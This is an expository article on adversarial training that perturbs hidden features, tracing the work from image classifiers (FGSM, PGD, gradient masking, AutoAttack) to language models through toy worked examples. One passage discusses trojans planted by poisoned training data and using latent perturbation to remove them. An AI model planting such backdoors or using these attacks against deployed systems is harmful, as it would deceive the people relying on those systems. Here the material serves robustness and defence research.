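# Adversarial perturbation of hidden features: from image classifiers to language models

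## Adversarial training and the places where a perturbation can be applied

Adversarial training aims to make neural networks reliable under small changes designed to cause errors. During training, an algorithm searches for the slight change to each example that most worsens the network's answer, and the network learns to answer correctly despite it. Most of this work alters the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. A smaller line of research instead alters the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. This research began with image classifiers in 2013, spread to text classifiers, and since 2024 has reached the large language models behind chat programs.

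A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a picture stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network does this in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple non-linear function, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers at an intermediate layer are the network's hidden features, also called activations or latent representations. The last layer gives one score per label, and the network returns the label with the highest score.

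Training adjusts the weights in those sums to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives the right label less probability. The gradient for any number in the computation is how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight, hidden feature and pixel in one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training uses the gradients for the weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradients for the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises.

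*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that a network misclassifies even though it is almost indistinguishable from one the network classifies correctly. Random changes do far less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise sixteen times as large made the digits hardly legible to a person, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

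Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial changes differ from random noise because their small effects add up. If every input to a weighted sum moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its own weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. A picture has thousands of inputs, so the shift can be large even though no single pixel has changed visibly. Random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them helps little. Digit classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random pixel noise still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

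### Finding the worst small change

Whether a change δ counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest amount by which any one entry changes. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation radius ε is the largest norm that an attack may use. CIFAR-10, a common dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per picture, and the usual max-norm radius of 8/255 lets every one of them change by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. If they all change by 8 steps, δ has an L2 norm of about 1.74. The usual L2 radius on the same pictures is only 0.5, but an attack can concentrate that entire change on a few pixels.

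For the max norm, the argument about weighted sums leads straight to an attack. Treat the loss as a straight-line function near x. The most harmful permitted change then moves every entry by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It requires one backward pass, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate of a simple digit classifier to 99.9%.

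The straight-line assumption breaks down when the loss curves within the radius. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

next x = Π( current x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The projection Π brings the point back whenever a step leaves the permitted region. In the max norm, it clips each entry to within ε of its original value. In the L2 norm, it shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε, and the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. The search often starts from a random point inside the region.

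Adversarial training wraps this search inside ordinary training. For each batch of examples, the attack runs with the weights fixed, and the network then takes one normal training step on the altered examples. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst point gives a valid downhill direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an attack that finds the worst point, and a ReLU network under PGD satisfies neither condition. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway because they observed that the worst-case loss still fell steadily. Their CIFAR-10 recipe took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, so each weight update needed seven extra forward and backward passes. Training on FGSM examples needs only one, but it can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks.

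### Measuring robustness, and mismeasuring it

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a specified attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. At a fixed perturbation radius, its robust accuracy fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on accuracy against all perturbations within that radius.

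The bound can be worthless because of gradient masking, which is apparent robustness that arises when the gradient gives an attack no useful direction, even though other search methods can still find adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Some used operations that have no gradient, while others added randomness or ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking.

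Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence's measured robustness may be overstated. One is that a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, and another is that attacks without access to gradients beat attacks with it. A third is that accuracy stays above zero when the radius is unlimited, since an attacker who may change everything can always win. Plotting the loss around an example also helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a more recent image defence and found a surface so spiky that plain gradient steps were unlikely to make progress. Much of the spikiness disappeared once the evaluators switched off the defence's random preprocessing.

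Masking can occur without being designed in. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant leaves its decisions the same, but pushes the probability of the top label so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. PGD then stops changing the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model. Dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to restore the gradients and lower the measured robustness.

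Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB looks for the nearest misclassified point, and Square Attack searches at random without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. For all but one of 49 models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One defence had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and zero under PGD with the other loss. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

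Robustness of this kind still comes with lower accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The most robust model reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual radius. Its clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

### Moving the perturbation inside the network

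Any layer can serve as a cut. Let f stand for the layers up to the cut and g for the rest, the sub-network, so that the whole network computes g(f(x)) and f(x) are the hidden features at the cut. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, set the two kinds of training next to each other. With θ for the weights, y for the right answer and a sum over the training examples, input-space adversarial training solves

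min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x + δ)), y )

and latent adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. The only change is that δ is applied to the hidden features instead of the pixels. FGSM and PGD still work, using the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. Szegedy and colleagues already trained on perturbed layer outputs in 2013, in the same paper that introduced the term "adversarial example".

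The move looks innocent, but a network small enough to work out by hand shows how much it changes. Take two inputs, x = (1, 0.5), and two hidden features:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) = 1.5

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 1.5

The sub-network combines h1 and h2 into a single number, margin = h1 − 0.8·h2 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the answer is right as long as the margin is positive.

The first attack perturbs the input, with a radius of 0.1 in the max norm. Near this x the margin equals 1.2·x1 − 1.8·x2 + 0.1, so the worst change lowers x1 by 0.1 and raises x2 by 0.1. This reduces the margin by 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.3 and leaves 0.1, so the classifier is safe at this radius. FGSM finds this worst case in one step because the network is exactly linear in this neighbourhood.

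The input attack moved h1 from 1.5 to 1.2. This shift of 0.3 is the largest that any permitted input can cause in either hidden feature, so 0.3 seems a fair radius for an attack on the hidden features. The hidden attack lowers h1 by 0.3 and raises h2 by 0.3, which reduces the score by 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.54 and makes the answer wrong.

| | Input | Hidden features | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.4 |
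| Input attack, radius 0.1 | (0.9, 0.6) | (1.2, 1.5) | 0.1 |
| Hidden attack, radius 0.3 | (1, 0.5) | (1.2, 1.8) | −0.14 |

The only input that produces the hidden features (1.2, 1.8) is (1, 0.8), which requires changing x2 by 0.3, three times the permitted amount. Each hidden feature is within or near its ordinary range of movement, but no permitted input can produce the combination. Lowering h1 by the full 0.3 requires a lower x1 and a higher x2, and these two changes cancel in h2, which is the sum of x1 and x2.

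The hidden states that permitted inputs can reach form a parallelogram with an area of 0.12. A latent attack can reach any point in a square with an area of 0.36 that contains this parallelogram. In mathematics, a relaxation replaces a complicated set of options with a larger, simpler one, and in this sense a latent attack is a relaxation of an input attack.

Some hidden states cannot be produced by any input, permitted or not. For example, no input makes a feature negative after a ReLU. Linear relations between features also rule out some states. If we add a third hidden feature, h3 = ReLU(x1), to the example, then h3 equals one third of h1 + h2 whenever all three features are positive. A perturbation that breaks this equation while keeping all three positive creates a state that no input can produce. Casper and colleagues note that in real networks, too, the map from one layer to the next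 does not usually cover all of the next layer's space.

Researchers who prove robustness also use relaxations, under a stricter rule. The relaxed region may contain activations that no input produces, "but it must never exclude a true activation" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) draw a larger, flat-sided region around all the activations that a bounded input change could cause, and check the worst point in it. If the classification is correct at that point, no permitted input change can make it wrong. They used this method to train a digit classifier whose error stays below 5.8% under any attack of radius 0.1 in the max norm.

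A loose region raises false alarms. In the example, the tightest upright box around the reachable states lets h1 move by 0.3 and h2 by 0.2, and its worst corner has a margin of −0.06, although the classifier is perfectly safe. (Wong and Kolter's own region would give the correct 0.1 here, since it is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off within the radius.)

Latent adversarial training drops the rule. Practitioners choose the radius, usually by trying several values, and nothing ensures that the hidden region contains all the states that harmful inputs can cause. In the example, a hidden radius of 0.1 lowers the margin only to 0.22. This attack is weaker than the input attack and does not come near the state (1.2, 1.5) that the input attack reaches. Even a large radius would not prove robustness, because PGD checks only some of the points in the region.

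### What the relaxation buys, and the trouble with the radius

One reason to accept such a loose substitute is that it saves computation. Backpropagation to the input passes through the hidden layers, so it computes their gradients anyway. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) uses these gradients to build perturbations layer by layer. An attack that takes several steps at one hidden layer also saves time, because each step reruns only the sub-network after that layer.

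Casper and colleagues instead target failures that are hard to provoke through the input. They argue that deeper layers hold compressed, more abstract versions of the concepts the network uses, so these failures may be easier to provoke by perturbing the hidden features. For example, poisoned training data may plant a trojan, a behaviour that one particular trigger sets off. Searching all possible inputs for an unknown trigger is infeasible, but perturbing the hidden features might activate the same internal mechanism without the trigger, and training could then remove the behaviour. This is a hypothesis, and it depends on the harmful state lying within the perturbation radius.

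There is a more practical reason to perturb hidden features in language models. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token cannot be moved by 0.01. A gradient step therefore cannot be applied directly to a prompt, but it can be applied to the word embedding, the vector that represents a token at the model's input, and to every hidden layer after that.

The drawback of perturbing hidden features is that the radius loses its meaning. A person can see that a picture altered by 8/255 deserves the same label, but can't make that check for a hidden shift of 0.3. The radius also depends on the arbitrary scale of the features. If we multiply both hidden features in the example by ten and divide their weights in the sub-network by ten, the classifier gives the same margin for every input, yet a hidden attack of radius 0.3 now reduces that margin by 0.054 instead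 of 0.54. A network can therefore do well in latent training simply by enlarging its features, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed in networks whose hidden units had no upper limit.

One feature may also vary a hundred times as much as another in the same layer, and a single radius does not account for this. Casper and colleagues tried to correct for it with a normalised distance but saw no clear difference in their results. They also clipped the perturbed features to the range of values in the current batch to keep the attack out of irrelevant parts of the hidden space.

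A more principled fix ties the hidden radius to the input radius. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, ran an ordinary input attack, measured in the max norm how far it moved the hidden features, and set the radius for that layer in proportion to the average. But in the two-feature example, this procedure gives a radius of 0.3, at which a safe classifier fails because the hidden-layer attack can shift every feature by the largest amount at once. Training against the hidden-layer attack therefore demands more robustness than training against the input attack. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the extra robustness protects against unforeseen attacks or wastes the network's capacity on states that never occur.

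The gap between the two kinds of attack is widest in language models. There are only countably many prompts, so the hidden states they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden features to change its behaviour. They proved, under mild assumptions about how the model was trained, that almost surely no prompt produces the resulting state. Even if the vector is built to reach another prompt's state, the match fails at the next token. The theorem covers only exact matches, so a prompt that came close might still cause the same behaviour. Searches in three widely used models found no close match, though no search can try every prompt.

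Mishra and colleagues conclude that a successful attack on hidden states is no evidence that a user could achieve the same result by typing. This does not count against latent perturbation as a training method. Casper and colleagues state that they want models to behave well on inputs their developers did not foresee, and that they are not defending against an intruder with access to the hidden layers. But it does mean that the method should not be judged by how well models resist latent attacks. Casper and colleagues test their models on altered images and on text.

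## Hidden-layer perturbation as a regulariser, 2013 to 2018

Researchers first perturbed hidden features mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still misclassify many new ones, and a regulariser is any change to training that narrows this gap. Two standard regularisers at the time were weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the squares of the weights, and dropout, which sets a random subset of the hidden features to zero at each training step. A worst-case perturbation resembles dropout, but it changes the hidden features in the way that most increases the loss instead of at random.

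### A pool of adversarial examples for every layer

Szegedy and colleagues tried the idea in 2013 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a network that had two hidden layers of 100 units each. Their attack was older and much slower than FGSM. It picked a wrong label l and looked for a small change r that would produce it, by minimising

c·|r| + L(x + r, l)

with a general-purpose optimiser, again and again for different values of the constant c. Running such a search for every image at every weight update would have taken far too long. They therefore kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the training data and continually replaced a random part of it with new ones.

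Each layer had its own pool of perturbed versions of its output, and all the layers above it trained on that pool. Training alternated between these pools and the original digits.

The network's test error on MNIST fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for carefully applied dropout. On the 10,000 test digits, that is fewer than 120 mistakes, compared with about 130 for dropout. A difference of about ten digits is weak evidence of an improvement over dropout, especially without a measure of variation across repeated runs. The improvement of about forty digits over weight decay is more convincing.

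Szegedy and colleagues saw an improvement only when they generated adversarial examples for the layers' outputs. In their initial observations, examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than examples for the input or lower layers. They left a systematic comparison for later.

### How training can cancel a hidden perturbation

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing only the input was enough to help, unlike in the earlier paper, which Szegedy and Goodfellow had also co-written. FGSM had made adversarial examples quick to compute, and the new training loss weighted the clean image and its FGSM version equally. In a network that already used dropout, the MNIST error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs.

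Perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input in networks whose units saturate, meaning that their output levels off however large their input becomes. In networks whose features had no upper limit, training enlarged the features until the perturbation had little effect. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that perturbing the input is usually better. They gave no error rates for the hidden-layer experiments, so the size of the difference is unknown.

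The two-feature network from the previous section shows how this escape works. At x = (1, 0.5), a hidden attack of radius 0.3 lowers its margin, h1 − 0.8·h2 + 0.1, from 0.4 to −0.14 and makes the answer wrong. Now double the incoming weights and halve the outgoing ones:

h1 = ReLU(4·x1 − 2·x2) = 3

h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2) = 3

margin = 0.5·h1 − 0.4·h2 + 0.1 = 0.4

The margin stays the same for every input, but the hidden attack now lowers it by only 0.3·(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.27, so a margin of 0.13 remains and the answer is correct. Doubling again would leave a margin of 0.265.

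| Incoming weights | Hidden features | Margin, no attack | Hidden attack, radius 0.3 | Input attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.4 | −0.14 | 0.1 |
| Doubled | (3, 3) | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| Doubled twice | (6, 6) | 0.4 | 0.265 | 0.1 |

The last column does not change. The network is now almost immune to the hidden attack but no more robust to the input attack, because it still computes the same function of the input. If the features have grown by a factor of s, the margin under the hidden attack is 0.4 − 0.54/s, which rises with s. Gradient descent on the perturbed loss therefore tends to enlarge the features, whether or not the classifier improves.

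In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function exactly the same, because ReLU(α·z) = α·ReLU(z) (Pal and Rai, 2026, *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*). This applies to each unit separately, so a deep network has one such adjustable scale for every hidden unit.

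Szegedy and colleagues had two safeguards against this, apparently by accident. Their network used sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Features limited to that range cannot keep growing relative to the perturbation, so training has to lower the loss in some other way, such as moving the features of different digits further apart. They also used weight decay, which penalises the larger weights needed to scale up the features. In the two-feature network, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones raises the sum of squared weights from 8.64 to 28.41.

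Goodfellow and colleagues tried rotating the vector of hidden features through a small angle instead of adding a perturbation to it. A rotation moves a vector in proportion to its length, so enlarging the features doesn't reduce its effect. In the example, rotating (1.5, 1.5) by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, gives roughly (1.17, 1.77) and a margin of −0.14. The same rotation applied to (3, 3) in the rescaled network also gives −0.14. With rotations they could train maxout networks, whose units have no upper limit on their output, but the regularising effect was much weaker than that of ordinary input perturbations.

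### Trouble at the last hidden layer

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that perturbing the final hidden layer leads to underfitting, in which a network fails to learn even its training data well. Their best results with hidden perturbations never involved that layer. The reason lies in what comes after it. Only one weighted sum separates the final hidden layer from the scores, and for a choice between two labels the worst margin within a max-norm radius ε has an exact formula:

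worst margin = w·h + b − ε·(|w1| + |w2| + … )

In the example this is 0.4 − 0.3·1.8 = −0.14. A sub-network with a hidden layer could avoid the penalty by being nearly flat around each training point and steep in between, but a weighted sum can't, because its slope is the same everywhere. Shrinking its weights reduces the penalty but also shrinks w·h, which makes the classifier less confident in every prediction. The lower layers can still help by moving the features further apart, but in an unbounded network they can do this just by scaling the features up, which makes the perturbation relatively smaller.

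This is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that the higher layers helped most, because in a network with two hidden layers the higher one is also the final one. The type of unit may explain part of the conflict, as may the much stronger optimiser used to generate the 2013 examples, but neither paper isolates the cause.

In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) directly compared perturbing the input with perturbing a hidden layer. They treated the lower layers as a representation of the image and the upper layers as a classifier, and formulated latent adversarial training as a min-max problem with the perturbation applied between the two. They approximated the worst perturbation with a single gradient step measured in the L2 norm. They then attacked the trained networks by perturbing the image pixels with the same kind of step, using a radius of 1.5 on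 MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7% | 20.1% | 88.7% | 74.7% |
| Input perturbed | 99.0% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 78.5% |
| Hidden layer perturbed | 98.6% | 67.3% | 83.2% | 60.4% |

On MNIST, hidden perturbation beat ordinary training and dropout. Dropout reached 98.2% accuracy on clean digits and 32.1% under attack. Hidden perturbation was less accurate than input perturbation on both clean and attacked digits, though some of that gap may come from the networks having different numbers of units. On CIFAR-10, hidden perturbation did worse than no adversarial training.

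Huang and colleagues blamed amplification, because a small change to the pixels caused a much larger change at the representation layer in their trained networks. A perturbation radius large enough to cover these larger changes at the hidden layer makes classification very difficult, while a smaller radius leaves out changes that matter. Szegedy and colleagues had calculated upper bounds on amplification in AlexNet, an early image classifier with eight layers. Their bounds for individual layers range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying those for the first five layers gives a factor of nearly 16,000. Actual amplification can be far smaller, since the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer hardly stretches.

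### Gradients borrowed from the previous batch

By 2017 image classifiers had dozens of layers, and nobody had shown whether perturbing hidden layers could help them. Separate pools for each layer were infeasible at that size. *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2018) introduced a version that adds almost no computation, because it takes its perturbations from gradients that training has already computed.

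The networks consist of blocks. Each block applies a convolution (a weighted sum over a small patch of the image, repeated at every position), then batch normalisation, then a ReLU. Batch normalisation gives each feature a standard mean and spread over the current batch, then applies a learned gain and offset.

1. Insert an extra layer after the batch normalisation in every block. It holds a stored perturbation r, which starts at zero.
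2. Run the first batch forward as usual. During the backward pass, each inserted layer stores the sign of the loss gradient that reaches it: r = sign(∇L).
3. Run the next batch forward. Each inserted layer now adds its stored signs, times a strength ε, to the new activations: h becomes h + ε·r.
4. Run the backward pass. It supplies the gradients for the weight update, and each inserted layer overwrites r with the signs from this batch.
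5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until training ends, then remove the inserted layers. The finished network runs at its normal speed and without any perturbation.

Unlike FGSM training, the method needs no extra pass to find the perturbation, but every image receives a perturbation computed for a different image, using slightly older weights.

The method multiplies the strength ε by the range of the gradients at each layer, so layers with larger gradients receive larger perturbations. This makes it easier for training to weaken the perturbation's effect by scaling up the features. If a network doubles its features and halves the outgoing weights, the gradients for the features are also halved. The perturbation is then half as large and each unit of it reduces the margin half as much, so the loss of margin in the two-feature example would drop to a quarter. Batch normalisation does not prevent this,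 because training can raise the learned gain. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa do not report whether the features grew.

### Why another image's gradient can do harm

Ideally, the perturbation for each image would move its features towards the class the network is most likely to confuse it with. Finding that class for every image takes time, so Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa instead used the gradient from an image of another class, which they argued points towards an adversarial class. They shuffled the data and gave each image the gradient signs from the same position in the previous batch. With ten equally common classes, the two images share a label only about one time in ten.

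They tested how much the perturbations reduced the accuracy of a small, ordinarily trained network that scored 92.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images. FGSM on the pixels with ε = 0.1 reduced its accuracy to 41.6%, while stored gradients from the previous image, added at all layers, reduced it to 21.7%. With ε = 0.2, the figures were 33.9% and 14.2%. Stored gradients added only to the pixels caused almost no drop. In a separate check, random perturbations of the hidden features left two classes easy to separate at strengths where the stored gradients mixed them up.

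The comparison with FGSM favours the stored gradients, since they disturb every layer and FGSM disturbs only one. The ε values are also not directly comparable, because one varies with the gradient range and the other is measured in pixel values. Still, the test shows that a gradient borrowed from other images can be adversarial inside the network. This fits an earlier argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that if a network behaves almost linearly, the direction of a perturbation matters more than its starting point, so a direction that harms the network's prediction for one image will often harm its predictions for others.

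The argument about the other class is weaker than it looks. At the output scores, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is negative for the right label and positive for all the others. Adding stored signs from a picture of a cat therefore lowers the cat score and raises every other score by the same amount. If the new picture is of a dog and the dog score was already highest, it stays highest. Signs from another picture of a dog would lower the dog score and raise the others, making an error much more likely. This reasoning may not hold in a convolutional layer, whose features serve many classes at once, but it is a reason to doubt the argument.

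*Adversarial Noise Layer* (You, Ye and colleagues, 2018) measured how far gradients from different images agree, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a small digit classifier, gradients from different images of one class had an average similarity of 0.77. Between that class and the nine others, the averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.09. The paper concluded that a stored gradient is not guaranteed to raise the loss.

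Both results can be right. A similarity near zero means that a very small step along the borrowed gradient leaves the loss about the same on average. The strength test used larger steps and perturbed every layer at once, along directions to which the network is sensitive and which random noise mostly misses. The similarities do suggest that a better choice of gradient should help.

You and colleagues tried two other ways to obtain the gradients used to perturb hidden layers. The first computes the gradient for the current images, which takes a second pass and nearly doubles the time for one round through the training data, from 14.3 to 27.6 seconds. The second takes 15.8 seconds. It stores one recent gradient per class and gives each image a gradient from its own class, whereas Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa recommended using one from a different class. On CIFAR-10, with a 16-layer VGG-type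 convolutional network, the test error was 6.2% with current gradients, 6.3% with gradients stored by class, 7.4% with gradients from the previous batch and 7.8% with ordinary training. The previous-batch figure equals the one Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa had published, as do the others in the same comparison, so You and colleagues probably copied it rather than rerunning the method.

You et al. also changed how the noise is scaled. They divide the gradient by its largest entry and multiply the result by the standard deviation of the layer's features. If the features double in size, so does the noise, so the network cannot reduce the noise's relative effect by scaling up all its features. In a separate comparison on the same kind of network, multiplying by the standard deviation lowered the error from 6.5% to 5.9%.

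A few years later, training methods that perturb only the input also reused perturbations computed for other images. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) adds the previous batch's perturbation to the current images, but only as the starting point for an FGSM step. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) describes the same procedure and acknowledges that the old perturbations do not correspond to the new images, but the new gradient step compensates for this.

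### Gains in clean accuracy

Stored gradients improved accuracy on unaltered test images in every network that Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa tested. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs. ResNets are deep networks with shortcuts that carry features past some layers, and WideResNets are ResNets with more features per layer.

| Dataset | Network | Without perturbation | With stored gradients |
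|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 92.1% | 92.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 80.75% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.1% | 59.2% |

The CIFAR results are averages over five runs. Most of the differences are several times the variation between runs, but the gains for VGG and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 are only about twice that variation. The WideResNet figures without perturbation come from earlier literature. Training the perturbed WideResNet gave equal weight to the perturbed and clean losses. This network, with 36.5 million weights, also beat a published network of the same family with 51 million weights and dropout, which reached 96.2%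 on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% on CIFAR-100.

The method adds to the gain from dropout. For VGG on CIFAR-100, dropout alone raised accuracy from 69.8% to 70.5%, stored gradients alone raised it to 72.3%, and both raised it to 73.1%.

In a further experiment, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (the usual random flips and shifts of the training images). They perturbed only the first layers, then extended the perturbation step by step to deeper ones. Accuracy was 89.4% without perturbation and 89.5%, 89.6%, 90.2%, 91.1% and 91.3% in the five settings, from shallowest to deepest. They took this as support for the earlier claim by Szegedy and colleagues that higher layers matter most. But each setting kept all the earlier perturbations and added more, so the gains could have come from the number of perturbed layers rather than their depth. A run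 that perturbed only the deepest layers would have distinguished between these explanations.

You et al. added random Gaussian noise to the hidden features as a control, which earlier work had lacked. The random noise made every network slightly worse. For VGG on CIFAR-10, it raised the error from 7.8% to 7.9%, while adversarial noise reduced it to 6.2%. They also reversed the sign of the adversarial noise, which made the training images easier to classify. The network then fitted 99.6% of its training images within a few rounds but misclassified more than half of the test images. Together, these controls show that the gain comes from the direction of the perturbation, not merely from adding noise.

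Why hidden perturbations should improve accuracy on clean images is a question about margins. In a linear classifier, a large distance between the training examples and the decision boundary implies a low test error. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, extended this result to deep networks by measuring the distance in all layers at once. They add a perturbation δᵢ to the output of each layer i, scaled by the length of the features that enter the layer:

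hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ·‖hᵢ₋₁‖

The all-layer margin m of a training example is the smallest combined size of the δᵢ, √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …), that makes the network misclassify it. For a network that fits all n of its training examples, the test error is then, up to logarithmic factors and a small extra term, at most

(C / √n) · √(average of 1/m²)

where C adds up the complexity of the layers. Networks that withstand larger perturbations in all layers therefore come with a better guarantee on new data. The scaling by ‖hᵢ₋₁‖ also puts a price on the escape. Doubling the features of one layer halves the harm done by the perturbation at that layer, but it doubles the perturbation at the next.

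Wei and Ma built a training method on this margin and improved both clean and robust accuracy on the CIFAR datasets. However, their theory gives only an upper bound on the error, so a larger margin does not necessarily lower the actual error. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to penalise small margins at the input, hidden and output layers. The margins grew measurably, but test accuracy did not improve significantly on data with correct labels.

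### The price in robustness

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa trained the same CIFAR-10 network in several ways and attacked the input pixels with FGSM at increasing radii. One variant perturbed the hidden layers with gradients from the current batch, which makes it possible to separate the effect of perturbing hidden layers from the effect of reusing gradients from the previous batch.

| Training | Clean | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.04 | Radius 0.1 |
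|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 49.6% | 34.7% |
| FGSM on the input | 88.7% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 77.1% |
| Current gradients, hidden layers | 90.9% | 87.8% | 83.9% | 69.9% |
| Stored gradients, hidden layers | 91.2% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 68.4% |

At radius 0.1, training on perturbed inputs keeps 77.1% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the stored-gradient method. On clean images the stored-gradient method is more accurate, at 91.2% against 88.7%. The two hidden-layer variants perform similarly throughout, so this trade-off comes almost entirely from where the perturbation acts rather than from the use of stored gradients. It appears only at larger radii, since at 0.02 the hidden-layer methods are more accurate on both clean and perturbed images.

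A smaller experiment suggests a mechanism. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa trained a network with two hidden layers on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and measured how strongly its features respond to input changes in different directions. Training on FGSM inputs weakened the response in all directions. Layerwise perturbation mainly weakened it in directions where it was already weak and preserved it in the strong directions, which presumably carry the differences between classes. The network trained with layerwise perturbation reached 43.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 40.5% for FGSM training and 39.5% for ordinary training.

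The trade-off may not be inevitable. You et al. perturbed the input as well as the hidden layers, and their VGG network kept 61.0% accuracy under FGSM attack at a radius of 8/255, compared with 53.9% for a network trained with FGSM. Its accuracy on clean images was also two percentage points higher.

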